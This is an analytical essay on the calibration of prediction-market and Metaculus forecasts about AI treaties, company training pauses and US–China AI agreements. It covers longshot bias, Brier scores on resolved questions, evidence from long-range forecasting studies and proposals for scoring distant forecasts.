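Page and Clemen's early study used 512,612 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Contracts priced at 20% paid out 15.3% of the time overall and 10.9% in politics. Errors were larger with more than 100 days left. However, prices very close to 0 or 100% were about right, which their model of waiting doesn't predict. The longest market ran for 649 days, so the study provides no direct evidence on four-year contracts.

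Bürgi and colleagues, in a paper first released in July 2025, studied the prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts during the last ten days before each market closed. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Lost interest explains almost none of this, since ten days of interest at 4% is about 0.1%, so something else made the contracts too expensive.

Their model fits the data only if traders overestimate small chances. It assumes that the average belief about an event with true probability q is

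q + β(0.5 − q),

with β at about 0.09. An event with a 1% chance then looks like a 5.4% chance to the average trader. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, reaches a compatible result from 41.6 million Kalshi trades: traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly resolve No.

Polymarket's record is less consistent. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, with an uncertainty range from a 47-cent loss to an 8-cent gain. These contracts lost an average of 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when every event counted equally, so that an election with 40 candidates counted once rather than 40 times.

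The losses were clearer in politics, at 16% per contract and 46% per dollar. Sports showed no such losses. These figures cover only markets that had resolved by late March 2026, so they exclude most of the long-dated AI contracts.

The evidence on locked-up money also conflicts. Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. These prices tended to be lower when settlement was further off, and correcting for the wait removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency. The discount for waiting was smaller in events that let traders who bet against several rival outcomes free part of their money early. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of cheap contracts lost no less in such events. Both results can be right if waiting matters mainly for near-certain bets with distant deadlines and most cheap bets lose money for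 other reasons.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how the bias varies with subject and time, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fits the equation

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(P/(1 − P)),

in which a slope b above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%. For Kalshi's political markets more than a month from closing, b was 1.73. For entertainment it was 0.96, almost no bias. In sports markets the timing can even reverse, since *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found good calibration in the middle of a contract's life and a sharp change near settlement.

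With the constant a left out, applying the political slope to the 13% price on the research pause gives 3.6%, while applying the entertainment slope gives 14%. Solflare lists the contract under science and technology, which is not one of Le's categories. Le warns that estimation noise accounts for roughly half of the variation in the slopes. Automatically applying the political correction would have lowered a price that was probably already too low, given the contract's broad wording.

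### When money is worth less if the bet wins

A moratorium is most likely after a disaster, when a dollar may be worth more or less to a trader than it is today. In the earlier example, a disaster has a 20% chance, and a treaty has a 59% chance if the disaster happens and a 3% chance if it doesn't, so the overall probability of a treaty is 14%. Interest aside, traders who all accept these figures would settle on a price that also weights each case by how much they value money in it.

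| Value of $1 after a disaster, compared with $1 otherwise | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| Half as much | 9% |
| The same | 14% |
| Twice as much | 22% |

Traders might value the payout less because they doubt the exchange would survive to pay it, or because there would be little to spend it on. They might value it more if a moratorium would ruin their other investments. Someone with large holdings in AI companies could sensibly pay 20 cents for Yes as insurance, even if they thought the chance was only 14%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, note that markets in contracts tied to future events usually combine risk sharing, fun and information.

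In the extreme case, a bet wins only if the trader is dead. *AI Doom Markets* (Kendiukhov) lists play-money markets on how AI might kill everyone, along with the moratorium market. A commenter there pointed out that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a Yes, and called them "mana-weighted polls". The moratorium market's price is more meaningful because traders could expect to survive a moratorium. But if the moratorium follows a catastrophe, a milder form of the same problem applies.

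### What a site without stakes avoids

Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, pay fees or use their forecasts as insurance. Someone who thinks a treaty has a 1% chance by 2030 can enter 1% today and lose nothing by waiting for the outcome. Metaculus accepts forecasts as low as 0.1%, while Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent.

Forecasters, like traders, may overestimate small chances, and vague resolution criteria affect both. Few people may update a forecast that won't be scored for years. The possibility of a disaster can also distort forecasts, as it does prices. If a forecaster would care about the score only if no disaster occurred, their best entry in the example above would be 3%, even under a proper scoring rule, because that is the chance of a treaty if no disaster occurs.

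In the winter of 2024–25, the Metaculus question on a company pause before 2026 and Manifold's copy of it both stood at 4%, with roughly a year to run. In this rough comparison, tying up mana had not visibly raised Manifold's price. No similar pair is known for an unlikely AI event several years away, where the difference between the two forecasts should be largest.

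## What the resolved questions show about calibration

Both forecasts put the chance of a company pause before 2026 at 4%, and apparently no company paused. That outcome supports a low forecast, but one result isn't enough to tell whether 4% was better than 1% or 10%. That would take many resolved questions, and few on AI treaties, US–China commitments or pauses have resolved.

### The scored questions

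A search of public pages on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, including archived copies, found eleven questions with a displayed forecast and a known or near-certain result. Earlier sections covered most of them. One they did not cover is Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023), on whether at least three leading laboratories would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026.

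Two more are conditional questions, which Metaculus scores only if a stated condition comes true. One is whether there would be a US–China AI treaty if the United States bans TikTok or forces its sale. The other is whether there would be a pause in training if, before 2025, no language model passes a test of autonomous replication (roughly, whether it can copy itself and keep running without help).

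The table uses the earliest surviving forecast for each question. "Last" means that only the final forecast survives. An asterisk marks a result inferred from public events rather than taken from the platform's own decision.

| What would count as Yes | Platform | Forecast | Time before deadline | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear review affirms that only humans may authorise nuclear use | Metaculus | 78% | Last | Yes | 0.048 |
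| China affirms the same by 2024 | Metaculus | 1% | Last | No | 0.0001 |
| Russia affirms the same by 2024 | Metaculus | 1% | Last | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 85 days | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China sign an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 6 days | No* | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty, if the US acts against TikTok | Metaculus | 1% | Last | No | 0.0001 |
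| Training pause over a dangerous capability, if no model passes the replication test | Metaculus | 1% | Last | No | 0.0001 |
| Three laboratories jointly commit to constrain their AI before 2026 | Metaculus | 10% | About 6 months | No | 0.01 |
| One of three companies pauses all large training runs before 2026 | Metaculus | 5% | About 15 months | No* | 0.0025 |
| Regulation causes a global pause "by 2025" | Manifold | 1% | 11 months at most | No* | 0.0001 |
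| States with half the world's people sign an autonomous weapons treaty by 23 March 2025 | Manifold | 29% | A few weeks | No* | 0.084 |

The table omits ten other results, all No, because no forecast survives for them. Three are branches of *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models before January* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), which asked Metaculus forecasters whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model after detecting dangerous capabilities. Another five are branches on whether company heads would sign the 2023 pause letter, and two concern nuclear pledges by other states and the commitments made at Bletchley. A Manifold market on whether Canada would sign the Council of Europe's convention resolved Yes, but its only surviving price, 99%, probably dates from after Canada had signed.

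The gaps in subject matter are more serious. No known question covered who would sign the Paris or New Delhi declarations, or whether the Washington summit would produce an agreement on AI. Governments reached most of their agreements at meetings like these, so the table contains too few events that happened. It also contains no forecast made more than about 15 months before a deadline, so it can't be used to test forecasts for 2030.

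### Why the average looks so good

The eleven forecasts have an excellent average Brier score of 0.013, compared with 0.091 for answering 0% every time. That lead comes entirely from the US nuclear review, the only event in the table that happened. On the other ten questions, answering 0% would have scored a perfect 0, while the forecasters averaged about 0.01.

One disputed resolution could make the average nearly six times as high. If Kalshi resolves its safety-pause contract to Yes because of OpenAI's two-week training pause, the 13% forecast from June 2026 will score 0.76, and the average over twelve questions will rise to 0.075. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert about a model's activity within 30 minutes. Such pauses may become routine, and each might count under a very literal reading of Kalshi's terms.

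The date of the forecast matters almost as much. The forecast chance of a company pause before 2026 was 5% in October 2024, 2.5% in Metaculus' display from mid-2025, and 0.1% by October 2025. The Brier score for a No resolution therefore falls from 0.0025 to 0.000001. On the question about a Chinese nuclear pledge, the last forecast scores 0.0001, but the community's score over the question's whole life was 0.017, the same as for a constant forecast of 13%.

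On the 2025 branch of the US–China treaty question, someone who forecast 0.1% without any research would have received a baseline score of 99.9, higher than the 98.2 Metaculus gave the community. The result also doesn't rule out a higher chance of a treaty. If the real chance had been 5%, a forecast of 1% would still have scored 98.6 in 19 cases out of 20.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that 20 independent questions all resolve No. If each event had a 2% chance, the probability of that result was 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If each had a 5% chance, it was 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the lower rate:

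(0.98/0.95)²⁰ ≈ 1.9.

A person who began with even odds between the two rates should now put 65% on the lower one, which still leaves considerable doubt. If 100 questions all resolved No, the ratio would be about 22, and the same person should be 96% sure of the lower rate. But even at a true rate of 2%, there is only a 13% chance of that happening. A single Yes among the 100 would reduce the ratio to about 9.

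The difference between a 2% and a 5% forecast can matter to a policymaker, who would expect two and a half times as many agreements at 5% and might prepare for them quite differently.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions on AI diplomacy rarely are. In December 2024 Metaculus showed chances of 1%, 35%, 59% and 71% that the United States and China would sign an AI treaty by 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. If they don't sign by 2040, all four questions will resolve No for the same reason. Treating the questions as independent would put the chance of four Nos at 8%, but the forecasts imply 29%, the chance of no treaty by 2040.

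Shared causes do even more damage. Imagine 100 questions on different agreements, all closing in the same year. In an ordinary year each agreement has a 1% chance. There is also a 5% chance of a disaster that year, which would raise the chance of every agreement to 80%. The average chance is then about 5%, but the probability that all 100 resolve No is

0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

If the questions were independent, a 5% Yes rate would produce 100 Nos only 0.6% of the time. Because the questions here are not independent, the same average rate produces 100 Nos more than a third of the time, which is more often than a 2% rate would if they were independent. A long run of Nos may therefore show only that no disaster has happened yet.

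The eleven scored questions overlap in the same way. The three on a US–China treaty all resolved No because there was no treaty, and China and Russia probably had similar reasons for not volunteering a nuclear pledge. Counting each group once leaves at most eight separate pieces of evidence.

### Accuracy over longer periods

Other subjects offer more data. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that particular states would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change or regions secede. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly but not too rarely. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of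 the border questions ended in a change.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat the simple rules of always predicting no change and always predicting the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When the specialists put a state's chance of declaring itself a nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

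This is the best evidence that people can forecast slow political change decades ahead, but it carries over only partly to AI treaties. The five changes on the 25-year nuclear questions came from three countries, because both groups had made forecasts about Pakistan and North Korea, so each was counted twice. The probability scale went up in steps of ten points, and the researchers told people to round anything nearer to 0 than to 10% down to 0. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were 0. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 4% one, which is the distinction most forecasts of AI treaties and pauses need. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and the period as placid.

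Individual forecasters did less well in a more recent test, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

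Metaculus' record suggests that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects. The table shows the average Brier scores, as of 2023, of its Community Prediction at different times before questions resolved.

| Time before resolution | All subjects | Questions | AI | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.112 | 1,463 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
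| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | None | 0 |

A year ahead, the forecasts about AI did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though on only 13 questions. On the same questions, another Metaculus forecast that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.107. In a later count of 64 AI questions, the two scores were much closer, at 0.207 and 0.182. Most of these questions probably concerned technical progress, so they provide little direct evidence about diplomacy.

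The rows don't cleanly show how accuracy changes with time because each one covers a different set of questions. Only questions that stayed open for at least three years can have a three-year forecast, and those tend to be about unlikely events, for which it is easy to get a good Brier score. The blogger niplav compared forecasts made between a day and ten years ahead on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Earlier forecasts were generally less accurate, but the two sites gave conflicting results.

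The direction of the errors is more consistent. In a sample of 798 resolved Metaculus questions, forecasts made less than a year ahead were well calibrated, but at longer range events happened less often than people had predicted. PredictionBook's users made the same mistake. The correction that best fitted their forecasts for more than five years ahead was

corrected forecast = 0.86 × original − 0.11,

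which turns 30% into 15%. But it didn't produce good calibration when tried on fresh data, and it turns anything below about 13% into a negative number. It is a reason to suspect that a 35% forecast of a treaty is too high, but it can't say whether 5% should be 2%.

### Forecasts that nobody can calibrate

Nuclear war is an extreme case of the same shortage. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) point out in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* that states have used nuclear weapons in only one war and have come close to using them in only a handful of later crises. Forecasters learn to calibrate by seeing many results, which here would mean many nuclear attacks and near misses.

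Researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held three workshops in 2024 with 36 experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chance of each step from there to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, their answers implied chances ranging from roughly one in eleven to practically zero, a difference of a factor of about 10²⁰. Participants' expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

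Part of this spread comes from multiplying several small probabilities. Five steps at 10% each give a chance of one in 100,000, while five steps at 1% give one in ten billion. The effect is smaller when forecasters split a treaty negotiation into three stages, but halving the probability of each stage would still cut a 6% forecast to 0.75%.

Treaty forecasters still have many more precedents to learn from, with well over a hundred past arms control agreements, although none limits AI. A mandated pause is closer to the nuclear case because no government has publicly ordered a halt to frontier training.

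### Whether to bet on the status quo

For most questions about treaties and pauses, this evidence supports predicting that nothing will happen. That prediction would have done well on almost every scored question and did well in the 2022 tournament, and long-range forecasters usually expect too much change. Anyone who gives an AI treaty a 20% chance within five years should be able to explain why this negotiation is more likely to succeed than most.

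The case against the rule is that its record comes from periods when nothing drastic happened. Tetlock and colleagues show how one drastic event could reverse such a record. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. There was no nuclear war, and the specialists scored much better. The researchers then rescored the same forecasts as if a war had broken out within the ten years. The specialists now scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

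That war is hypothetical, but AI progress did surprise forecasters in the 2022 tournament. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. AI progress was neither, and it is the main reason governments might agree to a treaty or order a pause.

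Choosing between forecasts of 1% and 5% requires a fairly precise estimate of how often such events happen. Under Metaculus' baseline score, 1% scores better on average only if fewer than about 2.5% of them happen. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 3%. The scored questions can't establish whether the rate for AI treaties is above or below these thresholds, since even 20 independent Nos would barely distinguish a 2% rate from a 5% rate.

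The tournament gave no evidence that even the median forecast was better than extending the trend. In AI diplomacy, governments have regularly signed declarations and opened dialogues while avoiding binding limits, so a "no change" forecast would give a high chance to another joint statement and a very low one to a treaty. The probability of a treaty should come mostly from identifiable shocks, such as a deadly AI disaster. Without a reason to think such a shock very unlikely, a 0.1% forecast for a treaty by 2035 would be overconfident, even if past questions have consistently resolved No.

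Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores when missing a catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm, because they penalize a confident miss far more heavily than the Brier score. Metaculus already uses a logarithmic score. But this kind of score can't help with forecasts for events that haven't happened, and a forecaster who expects no disaster may still accept the risk of a huge penalty.

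### Questions that resolve sooner

Platforms could test their forecasts sooner by asking about earlier steps toward a distant event. For a question about a treaty by 2030, forecasters could estimate the probability that the United States and China will announce formal treaty talks by the end of 2027. Such steps are more likely than the final treaty, so testing the forecasts takes fewer questions. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate with a likelihood ratio of 20 typically takes about 250 independent questions, while distinguishing 12% from 30% takes only about 33.

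For their 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute picked out about 20 developments that could push the world towards particular AI futures, then wrote forecasting questions on them. The developments that are easiest to score are often the least informative about the event that matters. For example, the nuclear project by Wehsener and colleagues included a question on China's share of high-impact AI publications, which forecasters expected to rise from about 24% in 2021 to 30% in 2027. Anyone will be able to check that figure in a public dataset, but it is only loosely connected to whether China would put AI in its nuclear command system.

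People who do well on short-term questions may not be the best long-term forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk. Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation specialists had better records than other participants, but the two groups made similar long-term forecasts. In 1997, the specialists' forecasts of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years averaged 29% and 40%, compared with 30% and 42% for everyone else. Giving the specialists' forecasts more weight would therefore barely have changed the overall estimates.

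*Save 2050* (2026) proposes a way to score distant forecasts without waiting for the event. A platform would settle them periodically, using early indicators and the later consensus of other forecasters, much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. This would give forecasters feedback, but it would also reward them for predicting what others will think. A forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong could lose points for years. Metaculus has already run a small version, a question on whether its own forecast for a new AI safety organisation would be above 52% on a certain day in 2025. The question resolved No, which showed what forecasters thought of the organisation's prospects but not how good those prospects were.

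Conditional questions address shocks more directly, because forecasters can estimate how likely a treaty would be if a disaster happened. But Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition fails, which is usually the more interesting one. In the pair of questions on a training pause, forecasters gave a 3% chance if a model passed the replication test and 1% if none did. No model passed in time, so only the 1% forecast was scored. If each disaster has a 5% chance of happening, a platform would need 20 independent conditional questions to expect one disaster branch to be scored.

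In the TikTok pair, 11 forecasters gave a US–China treaty a 1% chance if the United States acted against the app and 5% if it didn't. The United States acted and there was no treaty, but nobody can score the claim that the action made a treaty less likely, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Even if both forecasts in a pair are accurate, the difference between them might not show cause and effect. In another pair, Metaculus displayed May 2030 as the expected date of artificial general intelligence if three laboratories agreed to constrain their AI, and April 2028 if they didn't. The two-year gap might exist because an agreement would delay progress, but also because slower progress would make an agreement easier to reach.

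A third approach is to check whether related forecasts are consistent, which needs no resolved questions at all. The two Manifold markets on a global AI watchdog, at 64% and 40%, contradicted each other if every watchdog that satisfied the first would satisfy the second. The smallest correction, measured by squared changes, moves both to 52%. Whatever then happens, the corrected pair has a lower total Brier score than the original, by at least

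0.12² + 0.12² = 0.0288.

A platform could publish that number as a penalty on the day the contradiction appeared.

Some evidence suggests that consistent forecasters are also more accurate. A 10% risk over five years should grow to 19% over ten and 41% over 25 if the rate stays the same. Most people in the study by Tetlock and colleagues raised their forecasts too slowly as the period lengthened. The proliferation specialists, who were the most accurate on their subject, came closest to the correct figures.

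Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives every treaty a 0.1% chance by every date breaks none of the basic rules of consistency. In December 2024, the forecasts that the United States and China would sign an AI treaty almost exactly matched a constant yearly chance of signing. Starting from 35% by 2030, that constant chance implies 58% by 2035 and 73% by 2040, and Metaculus displayed 59% and 71%. By October 2025, Metaculus displayed 26%, 40% and 50% for the same three dates, a much larger fall than ten months without a treaty could explain.
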